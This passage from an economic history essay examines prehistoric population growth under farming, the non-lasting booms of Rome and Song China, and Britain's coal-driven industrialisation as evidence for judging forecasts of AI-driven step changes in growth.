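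Another weakness is that old remains rot or wash away, so the curve rises towards the present even if the population is flat. Zahid and colleagues correct for this with a formula that, for material around 8,000 years old, lowers the annual growth rate by about 0.014 percentage points. Downey and colleagues describe no such correction. Applying it to their figures would remove the slow growth of Europe's foragers. That fits the cemetery evidence, in which Downey and colleagues found no sign of growth before farming. The correction would also cut the farmers' average growth rate over the whole 1,260 years to roughly 0.025% a year.

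The dates themselves also contain errors. People sometimes burned wood that was already centuries old, and archaeologists take more samples at impressive sites. Downey and colleagues removed the most suspiciously early dates and merged those from the same site and period, which left 4,090 site-phases. The curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years also creates false spikes. Zahid and colleagues simulated a thousand sets of dates from a smoothly growing population and concluded that several of the short spikes in their own data were probably false, but many other fluctuations were real.

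Downey and colleagues defend the method by comparing its results with the cemetery data. The correlation between the two is 0.88 once they allow for larger farming settlements. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they smoothed both curves heavily, and two smooth curves that rise after farming arrives will correlate closely almost regardless of their other features. The cemetery data support the boom, but their later dip is not statistically significant, so the case for a collapse depends mostly on the radiocarbon dates.

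The foragers in the American comparison may still have been filling up empty land, since people had not been in the Americas for very long when the Wyoming and Colorado series begins. An established forager population might have grown much more slowly. The population in the series grew by 0.041% a year, which multiplied it about eighteenfold in seven thousand years. The curve levels off and then falls after 4000 BCE, though the data for the whole continent show no such break.

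If 0.04% was the worldwide rate, the usual population figures need revising. Steady growth at that rate from Kremer's 4 million people in 10,000 BCE gives about 30 million in 5000 BCE, compared with Kremer's figure of 5 million. The outlying estimate of 40 million that DeLong found but did not adopt would be much closer. The sixteenfold acceleration after 5000 BCE in Kremer's figures would then disappear. It would also be easier to believe that the gains from early farming went into population growth. On Kremer's numbers, population grew by only a quarter between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, while Morris's estimate of Western energy per person rose by 60%.

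### What the genes add

DNA from living people gives a third line of evidence. Lineages are less likely to die out in a growing population, so geneticists can use the family tree of today's lineages to estimate when their ancestors multiplied. *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions*, by the anthropologist John Hawks (2011), reviews a study in which Christopher Gignoux and two colleagues analyzed 425 people's mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. They found a sharp rise in population in West Africa beginning about 4,600 years ago, close to when archaeologists think farming began there. Lineages from southern Africa's hunter-gatherers showed no growth over the past 20,000 years.

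That is what we would expect if farming sped up growth. But the margin of error on the West African date runs from 3,000 to 10,000 years ago, and the region had an earlier expansion, starting about 38,000 years ago, which farming cannot explain. Hawks doubted the study's European result, a gradual rise around 12,000 years ago, because many ancestors of today's Europeans were living elsewhere at the time. Growth in western Asia would then show up in the study as growth in Europe.

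*An earlier revolution*, a later genetic study, notes that several teams using mitochondrial DNA had dated the growth of populations that took up farming to long before they produced any food. Perhaps population growth pushed people towards farming, rather than farming causing the growth. Europe's cemeteries show no such growth among foragers, but farming came to Europe from elsewhere, so this evidence can't show whether growth came first in the places where farming began.

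### From first planting to dependence on crops

Farming developed more slowly than biology required. Bowles cites work showing that people could fully domesticate a wild cereal in fewer than ten human generations. In practice, domestication took thousands of years, perhaps as many as five thousand for rice in China. Many groups grew a few crops for very long periods while still foraging for most of their food.

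Different places in the Middle East also contributed different crops and animals, and the combination that later spread to Europe took several thousand years to come together. Fort describes computer simulations that tested when this combination began to spread. If farmers had left Jericho at the date of the oldest farming remains there, nearly 12,000 years ago, they would have reached Europe about 2,000 years too early. A start around 7000 BCE, when the full set of crops and animals was in use, gives roughly the right arrival dates.

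Farming then crossed Europe at about one kilometre a year. The estimate Fort uses, 0.9 to 1.3 kilometres, comes from the oldest dates at 735 sites, plotted against their distance from the likely starting point. The pace varied a great deal from place to place:

- **Western Mediterranean, by sea:** 7.5 to 10.6 kilometres a year
- **Balkans:** 1.2 to 2.1
- **Northern coast of Spain:** 0.11 to 0.23
- **Alps:** 0.09 to 0.14

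Most inland expansions of farming or herding in Asia, Africa and South America also moved at roughly one kilometre a year. Fort concludes that most of them advanced because farmers' children moved to new land, and less often because neighbouring foragers took up farming or herding.

This speed gives a rough check on how fast the pioneers multiplied. In the simplest model of a spreading population, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1937, the front advances at

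v = d √(r / T)

where d is the typical distance between a person's birthplace and their children's, r is the growth rate of a population with plenty of land, and T is the length of a generation, about 32 years. Suppose families typically moved 40 kilometres. To advance one kilometre a year they would have had to grow by 2% a year, not far below the rate of European settlers in the Americas. If they had grown by only 0.04%, they would have had to move about 280 kilometres every generation. Fort thinks seafaring farmers in the western Mediterranean did move about that far, but it is hard to believe of people walking inland with cattle. (Foragers who took up farming would also have pushed the front forward, so 2% is on the high side.)

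Population may have grown around 2% a year at the frontier, while growth averaged 0.17% across a region during the boom and 0.04% or less over the following millennium. These rates are compatible because pioneers multiplied quickly for a few generations, then the land behind them filled up and growth there stopped or reversed.

### Whether growth itself sped up

Within any one European region, farming looks like a one-off gain in population, which rose for about four centuries and then fell part of the way back. This is not a step change under the definition used for AI forecasts, because the growth rate did not stay higher.

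For the world as a whole, a series of local booms can add up to what Hanson calls a growth mode, a long period of roughly constant exponential growth. Suppose farming raised population eightfold wherever it arrived, and took 4,000 years to reach everywhere. World population would then grow by an average of 0.05% a year over those 4,000 years, even if no single region grew for more than a few centuries. If farming only doubled local population, the average would be 0.02%.

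Population growth must have accelerated at some point. At 0.04% a year, a single couple would have produced 4 million descendants in about 36,000 years, and modern humans had existed for far longer than that by 10,000 BCE, so average growth must have been much slower for most of that time. This is good evidence that a lasting rise in the growth rate is possible, but weaker evidence that a new technology caused it, since the rise could have come before farming, with the move into new continents or the warmer climate that followed the ice age.

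It is nearly impossible to know how much farming raised the rate of population growth. Zahid and colleagues' comparison implies that farming made no difference to the long-run rate, while Kremer's population figures imply that the rate rose sixteenfold after 5000 BCE. If Europe's forager population was not growing at all, a multiple would be meaningless. Any multiplier that a forecaster takes from the farming transition and applies to AI therefore depends mostly on which population estimates they choose.

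The evidence on speed is better. People took thousands of years to come to depend on farming where they invented it, but population responded much sooner where farming arrived already developed. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* finds that on Kyushu, in southern Japan, population growth shifted markedly about a century after the first signs of rice farming. Even there, people had to clear land and raise children, and across continents farming spread mostly through migration. Its slow spread is therefore a poor guide to any technology that does not depend on families moving, and the centuries-long booms that followed its arrival are no precedent for output doubling within a few years.

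## Rome and Song China: growth that did not last

Early Europe's farming regions boomed for a few centuries and then lost part of the gain. The Roman Empire, at its height in the first two centuries CE, and China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) later followed a similar pattern in far larger economies. Both had big cities, busy trade and improving techniques, but neither went on to industrialise.

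The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such an episode an "efflorescence", a fairly sharp upturn in population and output that lasts for generations and then levels off or reverses. He argued in 2002 that many occurred before industrialization and that most were not the first stage of an industrial revolution. Forecasts based only on the transitions to farming and industry omit these episodes.

### How high Rome rose

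Morris estimates that energy capture in the Western core rose from 23,000 kilocalories per person per day in 500 BCE to 31,000 in 1 CE. That is about 0.06% a year, two and a half times the average rate over the previous 4,500 years. By 700 CE energy capture had fallen to 25,000, and the West did not regain the Roman level until about 1700.

Scholars who estimate Rome's GDP find a much poorer empire. Keith Hopkins started from a minimum of 250 kilograms of wheat per person a year, added a third for seed, and guessed that actual output was about 50% higher than that total. Raymond Goldsmith allowed 200 sesterces (a Roman coin) a year for food, added 75% for other private spending, and then added 30 sesterces for government and investment, for an average of 380 per person. Maddison kept that average but estimated that taxes and tribute made incomes in Italy two-thirds higher than elsewhere.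 Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, put the empire's total income at close to 50 million tons of wheat a year, for about 70 million people.

Morris converted these incomes into the energy of the wheat they would buy:

| Estimate | Area | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Hopkins | Empire | 4,400 |
| Smil | Empire | 4,600–7,700 |
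| Scheidel and Friesen | Empire | 6,500 |
| Goldsmith, Maddison | Empire | 7,600 |
| Maddison | Italy | 12,700 |
| Morris | Western core | 31,000 |

The agreement among the GDP figures is weaker evidence because the estimates share a source. Milanovic (2019), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, points out that almost all Roman income estimates go back to Goldsmith's figure for AD 14. Scheidel and Friesen tried several methods to avoid this dependence, but the archaeologist Kim Bowes objected that their results were still not independent.

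Scheidel (2022), in *Roman economic performance and inequality*, responded to such criticism by replacing single values with ranges of 60 to 90 million people and $1,125 to $1,700 of output per person, in 2011 dollars. Total output averaged $100 billion across his 5,000 simulations, about a seventh more than the 2009 estimate. He thinks anyone who argues that Rome was richer still must explain how it outperformed seventeenth-century France without better technology.

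Roman wages are consistent with Goldsmith's figure once they are adjusted for days without work and for dependents. In the first few centuries CE, a day's pay in the city of Rome bought wheat containing 15,500 to 43,000 kilocalories, and the average for Rome and Pompeii together was about 25,000. These amounts seem to support Morris, but workers earned them only on working days and often had to feed other people. If a man worked 220 days a year and supported one person who earned nothing, 25,000 per working day comes to about 7,500 per person per day, almost exactly Goldsmith's figure.

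Morris's better argument is that the GDP estimates leave out most of the fuel and building material. Hopkins and Goldsmith began with food and added a third or three-quarters for other things. Cook's figures imply that the addition should be more than 300% even for ordinary advanced farmers. A farmer in a cold climate might burn 2.5 tonnes of plant fuel a year, which contains more energy than Goldsmith's whole total. Families gathered much of their fuel themselves, and firewood is cheap for the energy it contains, so fuel would add little to GDP.

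Morris only "suspects" his own figure for Roman Italy, an addition of about 400%. Smil, at the low extreme, allows each Roman just 180 to 200 kilograms of wood a year, as little as some tropical hunter-gatherers burned.

So income measured in wheat is a poor guide to energy, but 31,000 could still be much too high. If the true figure was 20,000, energy per person grew by 0.028% a year from 1 CE to 1700, rather than the 0.002% implied by 31,000. Rome would then be part of a slow rise, rather than a peak that was not reached again for seventeen centuries.

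### Lead in the ice

Physical remains can't establish the level, but they show a rise and a fall. Roman smelters released lead into the air, and some of it blew to the Arctic. *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this lead from three ice cores. Lead reached a first peak late in the second century BCE, dropped almost to background levels during the political crisis of the next century, and rose sharply from about 15 BCE. It then stayed high until the Antonine Plague, an epidemic that began in 165 CE. Lead pollution did not exceed that level again until after 1000 CE.

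Researchers disagree about whether lead pollution tracks the whole economy. Pavlyshyn, Johnstone and Saller (2020), in *Lead pollution and the Roman economy*, did not find the growth trend they expected over about five centuries. Oddo, Traverso and Verboven (2026), in *Economic dynamics of the Early Roman Empire*, reply that the empire's borders changed over such a long period, and that its uses of lead probably did too.

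A study covering only 27 BCE to 180 CE found that summer temperatures, coin output and war explain up to a quarter of the yearly variation in lead. Lead was higher in warm summers, when harvests were probably better, and lower in wartime and in years when the state minted more silver. This is decent evidence that lead reflects good and bad years, but it doesn't show how much larger the economy was in 150 CE than in 50 BCE.

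The number of known shipwrecks also rises and falls, but this evidence is flawed. Divers mostly find ancient wrecks by their heaps of amphorae, the clay jars that held wine and oil, and shippers began replacing amphorae with wooden barrels in the second century CE.

The decline on land is much harder to dispute. After 200 CE, smaller buildings of wood and clay replaced stone and brick houses, and aqueducts and sewers stopped working. Morris traces a steep fall in living standards that had reached Britain by 450, Gaul by 500, Italy and Spain by 600, and North Africa and the Aegean by 700. He estimates, admittedly from impressions, that energy capture per person in the core fell by about a fifth, while population fell too. The economy shrank even though some of its most useful technology, including watermills and heavier ploughs, was still spreading during these centuries.

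### Song iron, coal and output

Song China's reputation for growth comes largely from its iron production. Hartwell estimated iron output in 1078 at a figure that later scholars report as either 125,000 or 150,000 tons. His *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise* (1966) compared China's development between about 750 and 1100 with Europe's from the Crusades to the eve of the French Revolution.

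The surviving records show only that the state received about 3,300 tonnes that year. Hartwell took this to be a 10% tax on one part of the industry and scaled it up to estimate total output. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, finds the total credible but the method "seriously flawed".

Broadberry, Guan and Li (2018), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, use the historian Liu Sen's estimate that iron output peaked at only 13,500 tons. Liu added up the iron used for coins and the iron the government bought. His estimate may be too low, since it could miss iron that private smiths sold to farmers. Asia for Educators' teaching site *Song Dynasty China* still gives Hartwell's figure of 125,000 tons, along with a sixfold increase since 800.

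The dispute over iron output makes little difference to estimates of the economy's size. Broadberry and colleagues' sensitivity tests imply that iron was about 0.2% of Song GDP, so even Hartwell's 150,000 tons would raise the total by only about 2%.

The evidence that ironworkers burned coal is stronger. Wood was running short, and Song texts suddenly contain many references to coal. Wagner also describes radiocarbon tests on three cast-iron objects from the Song and Yuan periods, which gave ages of 11,540 to 13,840 years. Coal is too old to contain radiocarbon, so iron made with it appears far older than it is. The results fit a mixture of seven parts coal to three parts charcoal, though some of the coal may have come from a second furnace that remelted the iron. Three objects can't show how much coal the country burned, so coal's share of Song energy remains unknown.

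Broadberry and colleagues reconstructed Song China's GDP from records of land, crop yields, industry and services. They found that it grew by 0.87% a year from 980 to 1120, multiplying output by 3.4. That is faster than world output grew between 1700 and 1820. But population grew at the same rate, so output per person did not rise. A new variety of rice helped raise rice yields by 18%, but this only partly offset the decline in land per person.

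Later work has changed this picture very little. Broadberry, Guan and Li's *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2021), a restatement with the same main title, lowers estimated output per person under the Northern Song by 2.6% on average. In *Regional variation of GDP per head within China, 1080-1850*, Broadberry and Guan (2022) estimate that output per person around the capital, Kaifeng, was more than twice the national average. They conclude that China was the world's leading economy at the time, which means it was richer than other countries even though its growth did not raise incomes.

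### Why the growth stopped

The reasons these economies shrank may differ from the reasons they failed to industrialise. The Antonine Plague killed an estimated 5 to 10 million people, roughly a tenth of the population, and the long period of high lead pollution ended when it struck. But energy per person in the Roman core fell along with population, whereas in a Malthusian economy a plague should leave the survivors better off, as the Black Death did for European labourers.

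The most likely reason Rome's growth did not last is that much of it was "Smithian", after the economist Adam Smith. It came from regions and workers specialising in what they did best and trading with one another. That kind of growth needs safe transport and a large market, so it can reverse when an empire breaks up.

Climate and later epidemics probably deepened the decline. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (2026) reports that lead emissions continued to fall between 500 and 1000. It lists a second great plague, a colder climate and the weakening of the western Roman state as likely causes, but says their relative importance is still disputed. These all came well after the second-century peak, except perhaps the early stages of political weakening, so they do not explain the original downturn well.

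In China, invasion is the obvious cause of the fall. The Jurchen, a people from the north-east, conquered northern China in 1127, including two neighbouring prefectures that had supplied more than 75% of the state's iron quota. The Mongols conquered the rest in the following century. GDP and population were much lower in 1400 than in 1120. But invasion cannot explain the earlier lack of growth in output per person, which had already been flat for 140 years when the Jurchen arrived.

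A shortage of land is more convincing as the main limit on China's growth than a shortage of wood, which coal was already relieving. Farmland per person fell from about 0.6 hectares at the Song peak to 0.2 by the late Qing dynasty, in the nineteenth century. The historian Mark Elvin called China's position a "high-level equilibrium trap", in which farmers were already getting about as much as traditional methods allowed and a growing population consumed the surplus.

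Neither economy had a machine that could turn heat into motion on a useful scale. Coal could replace charcoal in a Song furnace, but people, animals, wind and water still had to do the ploughing, pumping and grinding. According to The Roots of Progress' *Why no Roman Industrial Revolution?*, the historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022) that Britain industrialised by a very specific path through coal mines, steam engines and textiles. Rome had no coal mines that needed draining and no textile industry ready to use steam.

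This fits Rome better than China, which had coal and a large iron industry but built no steam engines. Devereaux also accepts that there might have been another path. Since every later industrial economy could borrow from Britain, there is no second independent case to check.

### Forecasts from 100 and 1080

Suppose somebody in 100 CE had known Morris's figures and expected the growth of 500 BCE to 1 CE to continue. They would have forecast energy capture of 44,000 kilocalories per person per day in 700 and 81,000 in 1700. Morris's estimates for those years are 25,000 and 32,000. (For 1900 the forecast would have been 91,000, and his estimate is 92,000, but that is a coincidence.)

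Romans had no such figures, but they could reasonably have been optimistic. *Romae Industriae*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists stable government, property rights, better technology and centuries of rising income among Rome's advantages. It quotes the orator Aristides, who told the Romans in the second century, "What one does not see here does not exist."

An observer in 1080 who extrapolated Song GDP growth would have expected output to rise sixteenfold by 1400. The poet Su Shi had just written about coal newly found near his city, describing the iron production it made possible as "vast without limit" (Wagner's translation). Coal later powered the Industrial Revolution in Britain, but China's output per person was about 30% lower in 1840 than in 980.

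An observer in Song China in 1080 could have seen a warning by splitting GDP into population and output per person, because only population was growing. The same test would have given no warning in Rome, where energy capture per person had risen.

To turn such cases into odds, assume that every step change begins as an upswing. The chance that a given upswing becomes one is then

P = S / (S + F)

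where S is the number of upswings that became step changes and F is the number that faded. Someone who studies only successes sets F to zero and gets 100%. With Britain as the one success and Rome and Song China as failures, P is one in three. Goldstone also counts the Dutch golden age and eighteenth-century China as efflorescences, and adding them makes it one in five.

These fractions are very rough. The list omits small or poorly documented upswings, so F is probably too low, which makes the odds look too good. But later economies inherited the knowledge of earlier ones, so Rome's failure is weaker evidence about Britain's chances in 1750 than about those of another ancient empire.

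The examples of Rome and Song China matter most to a forecaster whose main evidence is a period of fast growth. Several years of unusually fast growth in an economy adopting AI would, on their own, be weak evidence of a step change. Evidence that AI had removed a limit on growth would be much stronger, just as a working steam engine was a better reason for optimism than a century of rising iron output.

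## Britain's change from wood and muscle to coal

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Britain then had a practical machine for turning heat into motion, which Rome and Song China had lacked. Even so, its economy grew by less than 1% a year until about 1780, and did not average more than 2% until after 1830.

The historian E. A. Wrigley writes in a VoxEU article that the economists Adam Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo all ruled out prolonged growth, because food and nearly every raw material came from a fixed area of land. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the resulting stagnation would "necessarily be rendered permanent by the laws of nature". By then coal supplied about four-fifths of the energy used in England and Wales.

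### Energy use from the 1560s to the 1850s

Wrigley's energy series for England and Wales, which draws on work by the historian Paul Warde, counts the food people ate and the feed their working animals ate, along with firewood, wind, water and coal. The figures here are in petajoules a year. (A petajoule is a million billion joules, or about 240 billion kilocalories.)

| Decade | People | Working animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total |
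|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 15 | 21 | 21 | 0.8 | 7 | 65 |
| 1600–09 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 1.1 | 15 | 78 |
| 1650–59 | 26 | 28 | 22 | 1.8 | 39 | 117 |
| 1700–09 | 27 | 33 | 22 | 2.4 | 84 | 169 |
| 1750–59 | 30 | 34 | 23 | 4.1 | 141 | 231 |
| 1800–09 | 42 | 34 | 19 | 14 | 409 | 517 |
| 1850–59 | 68 | 50 | 2 | 26 | 1,689 | 1,835 |

Coal overtook firewood in England in the early seventeenth century. *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites Smil's estimate that the world did not reach this point until the late nineteenth century. By the first decade of the eighteenth century, before Newcomen built his steam engine, coal burned for heat supplied half of all energy in England and Wales.

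Total energy use rose 28-fold over the whole period, with population growth and higher use per person contributing about equally. Wrigley puts England's population at 3.0 million in 1561 and 16.7 million in 1851. Dividing the energy totals by these numbers gives about 14,000 kilocalories per person per day at the start and 72,000 at the end. Both results are somewhat too high because the energy totals include Wales and the population figures don't, but the fivefold rise should be about right. The later figure is close to Cook's 77,000 for western Europeans in 1860. The earlier one is well below the 21,000 that Morris suggests for England several centuries before, partly because Wrigley's categories leave out building timber, wool and other raw materials.

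### Slow national growth, fast industries

The best recent estimates of British output come from Broadberry and four colleagues, who worked in much the same way as he later did for Song China. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, gives the growth rates for periods of uneven length. Averaging them over the same years as the energy figures, measured from the middle of one decade to the middle of another, allows a comparison:

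| Period | Coal, per year | Total energy, per year | British output, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1565–1605 | 1.9% | 0.5% | |
| 1605–1655 | 2.0% | 0.8% | |
| 1655–1705 | 1.5% | 0.7% | |
| 1705–1755 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1755–1805 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1805–1855 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Coal use grew more slowly in the half-century that included Newcomen's first engine than in any other period in the table. After 1755 energy use grew faster than output, and by 1855 the economy used about two-thirds more energy per unit of output than it had a century earlier. That figure is approximate because the output data include Scotland. Judging the Industrial Revolution by energy alone would therefore overestimate how much output growth sped up.

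Earlier historians overestimated British economic growth in this period. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's figures, which were standard in the 1960s and 1970s, implied growth of 2.7% a year from 1801 to 1830. In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley independently concluded that this was much too high, and Broadberry's group has since put it at about 1.6%. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to adjust their income figures for inflation.

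A separate mistake had exaggerated the growth of industry. According to Broadberry and van Leeuwen's *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (2010), the economist Walther Hoffmann had data only for industries that made up 56% of industrial output. He scaled these industries up to represent the whole, which roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew about 23-fold, or 7% a year, and iron output rose four and a half times. Most other industries grew by between 40% and 200% over the same 45 years. Bakers, brewers, tanners and wool weavers still produced more than the new factories did, but Hoffmann's index in effect replaced much of their output with extra cotton output.

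Later research found that Britain was more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than people had thought, so output per industrial worker must have grown faster than Crafts and Harley first estimated. But Crafts found in 2014 that their account of slow national growth remained basically intact.

### What a small, fast sector adds

The slow national figures are mostly a matter of arithmetic. If a fast-growing sector makes up a share s of the economy, national growth is

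g = s × g₁ + (1 − s) × g₂

where g₁ is the sector's growth rate and g₂ is the growth rate of everything else. A sector that makes up 5% of the economy and grows by 10% a year adds only half a percentage point. If everything else grows by 1%, the national rate is 1.45%.

The contribution increases as the sector takes up more of the economy. How quickly that happens depends on prices, because s is the sector's share of the value of output. A fast-growing product usually gets cheaper, as cotton cloth did, and a lower price holds down its share. This table compares a sector whose price keeps pace with other prices and one whose price falls by 5% a year relative to them:

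| Years from the start | Share, steady price | National growth | Share, falling price | National growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 22% | 3.0% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 40 | 62% | 6.5% | 17% | 2.5% |

The sector grows to half the economy in about 34 years if the price holds steady, and in about 86 years if it falls. No British industry grew by 10% a year for that long, so the real effect was slower still.

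Steam made up much less than 5% of the economy for most of this period. Crafts estimates that between 1760 and 1830 it added 0.014 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour and capital. Over seventy years that comes to about 1%. Productivity as a whole also grew slowly. From 1800 to 1830, extra hours of work and extra capital account for about 1.4 of the 1.6 percentage points of annual output growth.

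Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trend lines to the Broadberry group's estimates of output per person. The trend grew by 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% from then until 1707, 0.27% from 1707 to 1822, and 1.03% afterwards. They chose the break dates by eye, helped by the historical record, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better, so 1822 is only an approximate turning point. But there were clearly two accelerations, and the first came half a century before Newcomen's engine.

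### How coal and engines worked together

Before coal, nearly all heat came from burning wood, and nearly all motion came from the muscles of people and animals, who lived on plants. Wind and water added little. Making more iron required more woodland for charcoal, and more transport required more pasture for horses, so every kind of growth competed for the same land.

Coal freed the economy from part of this limit. Wrigley reports in *The Path to Sustained Growth* that an acre of woodland yielded about a ton of dry wood a year, and that two tons of dry wood give about as much heat as one ton of coal. A ton of coal a year could therefore replace about two acres of trees. Assuming 27 gigajoules per ton of coal, the coal burned each year in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century replaced 6 million acres of woodland, about a sixth of the country. By the 1850s the figure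 was 125 million acres, more than three times the country's area.

The calculation shows that wood could never have supported an economy of that size. It doesn't measure how much land coal actually released, because the price of wood would have soared long before people burned that much. Other crops couldn't have supported the economy either. Wrigley estimates that, even on generous assumptions about yields and farmland, all the plants in England and Wales could have captured energy equivalent to about 56 million tons of coal a year. By the 1850s people there were burning at least that much coal.

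Switching to coal was easy where a metal pan or vat kept the fuel away from the product, as in making salt or dyeing cloth. Smelting iron was harder because impurities passed from the coal into the metal, and ironmasters needed decades of trial and error to solve the problem. Ploughing, weaving and hauling still needed muscle, as in Song China, and muscle wastes most of its fuel. A man who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day needs at least 1,500 of them to stay alive, leaving at most 1,000 for work.

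The steam engine let people use coal for these jobs too. The first engines burned so much fuel that they were practical almost only at coal mines, where coal was very cheap. There they drained deeper seams, which increased the supply of coal. Ironmasters used the coal to make cheaper iron, engineers used the iron for engines and rails, and railways then made coal cheaper to deliver. Kander, Malanima and Warde (2013), in *Power to the People*, call a group of technologies that support one another in this way a "development block". Growth in one industry now often lowered costs in the next, whereas growth in the older economy had tended to raise costs because farmers had to use worse land.

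The feedback was slow to start. Land transport depended on horses until the railways of the mid-nineteenth century, and Wrigley dates the end of the Industrial Revolution to about the same time, when steam became industry's main source of mechanical power.

### Measuring the escape from land

If land really was the limit, its importance should have fallen as coal use rose. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tested this with English wages and population from 1250 to 1870. Their model of the economy is

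Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

where Y is output, A is productivity, Z is land, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α measures dependence on land: 1% more land raises output by α%. The higher α is, the more steeply wages fall as the population grows.

Bouscasse and colleagues used the plague to estimate how wages respond to changes in population. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown much by then, the same number of people would have earned more. The researchers conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

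For the years after 1760, they also used land rents. England's population and capital were growing fast, which should have made land scarce and rents rise sharply, but rents rose only modestly. The model can fit this only if land was becoming less important, so its estimate of α falls from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. If they instead hold α fixed, productivity has to grow by 16% per decade in the nineteenth century to explain why wages rose. On this account, much of the acceleration came from production depending less on land, and a smaller part came from faster productivity growth.

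By 1860, Britain had only partly escaped the tendency of population growth to lower wages. According to the model's equations, doubling the population would have cut wages by almost 40% before 1760 and by about 27% in 1860.

Bouscasse and colleagues credit coal-powered steam engines with most of this change, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their model does not include fossil fuel and infers land's importance from rents. Imported grain, timber and cotton would also have held rents down by letting Britain use other countries' land. α also starts falling in the 1760s, when steam power contributed almost nothing by Crafts's estimates. Imports and coal burned for heat could each explain part of the early fall.

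The dates Bouscasse and colleagues give for the start of growth are also open to dispute. They estimate that English productivity almost doubled between 1500 and 1850, while the economic historian Gregory Clark's series shows it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But Clark's earlier series contained an error that produced a false drop of about 22% around 1540, and Clark himself found the fluctuations in his figures hard to explain. Crafts and Mills, who used output data instead of wages, also found that growth began in the seventeenth century, though about sixty years later than Bouscasse and colleagues did.

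A second model treats energy itself as the limit on growth. Economists often leave energy out of growth models because it accounts for a small share of spending, generally less than 10% in modern economies. Kander and colleagues object that energy can be cheap and still be essential. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, put this idea into a standard growth model by assuming that capital and labour cannot easily replace energy. They used 200 years of Swedish data to estimate how easily capital and labour can do so.

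A simple formula of the same type shows what follows. Let X be capital and labour combined, E be energy, and output be

Y = 2XE / (X + E)

If X and E both equal 1, output is also 1. Doubling X then raises output by only a third, and no amount of extra capital and labour can raise it above 2, because energy limits it. If energy is abundant, with E equal to 20 and X still equal to 1, doubling X raises output by 91%, while doubling E raises it by just 2%. Energy seems unimportant in the second economy only because it is already plentiful.

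According to a summary on Resilience, Stern and Kander found that more energy, and better ways of using it, drove most Swedish growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Later, technology that made labour more productive became the main driver. Sweden industrialised after Britain and could import British techniques, so this is only indirect evidence about Britain. Still, it independently supports the evidence from English land rents.

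### Why Britain, and why then

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised because its wages were high and its coal was cheap. An engine that replaces ten workers and burns a ton of coal a day pays for itself if the ten wages exceed the cost of the coal and the engine, which was far more likely in Britain than in a country with low wages and expensive fuel. This explains why people in Britain found it worthwhile to develop the first engine even though it was so bad. Visualizing Energy's *The price of household heating in England, 1300-2000*, which uses data from the energy historian Roger Fouquet, reports that coal cost about half as much as wood fuel.

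There is good evidence that coal mattered. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields grew faster than others, but only after 1750. By then the English had burned coal heavily for over a century without fast growth. The timing shows that Allen's argument depends on new uses for coal, which made it much more valuable, as well as on its low price.

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives that knowledge the most weight. He argues that Enlightenment Britain had people who valued practical experiments and shared their results, and craftsmen skilled enough to build what inventors designed. This helps explain why engineers kept improving the steam engine for more than a century after Newcomen. His argument is harder to test than Allen's, because curiosity is harder to measure than prices. O'Brien adds in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture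 in Global Economic History?* that much of the knowledge was not British. Lancashire's cotton makers, for instance, relied on dyeing and printing skills from India, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and France.

If Bouscasse and colleagues are right, productivity had been growing for almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown. The popular argument that better political institutions started growth usually begins with that revolution. On this dating, the new institutions may have helped growth continue, but they can't have started it. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest earlier candidates, including printing, the Reformation and wider trade, though they can't distinguish between these with their data.

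O'Brien divides the process into two stages. First, fertile land, accessible coal and a navy that protected trade made Britain unusually productive for a farming economy. Then new technology raised productivity further. These stages fit the two accelerations that Crafts and Mills found. They also make the rival accounts easier to combine. Bovari and Court (2020) try to do so in a single model in *Energy, Knowledge, and Demo-Economic Development in the Long Run*.

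Wrigley complains that historians have focused on how England's growth began and paid too little attention to why it didn't stop. His complaint is fair, since Rome and Song China also had long periods of growth that eventually faded. The evidence that coal kept England's growth going is much stronger than the evidence that coal started it. England's slow growth after 1600 could have faded too, but it is very hard to see how an economy that depended on wood and muscle could have kept growing at 2% a year through the nineteenth century.

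### From the first engine to fast growth

About 120 years passed between Newcomen's engine and the 1830s, when national growth rose above 2% a year. The gap was about 60 years if counted from 1769, when James Watt patented a much more efficient engine. Productivity growth took even longer to increase: it was 0.19% a year from 1800 to 1830 and did not reach 1.34% until 1856–73.

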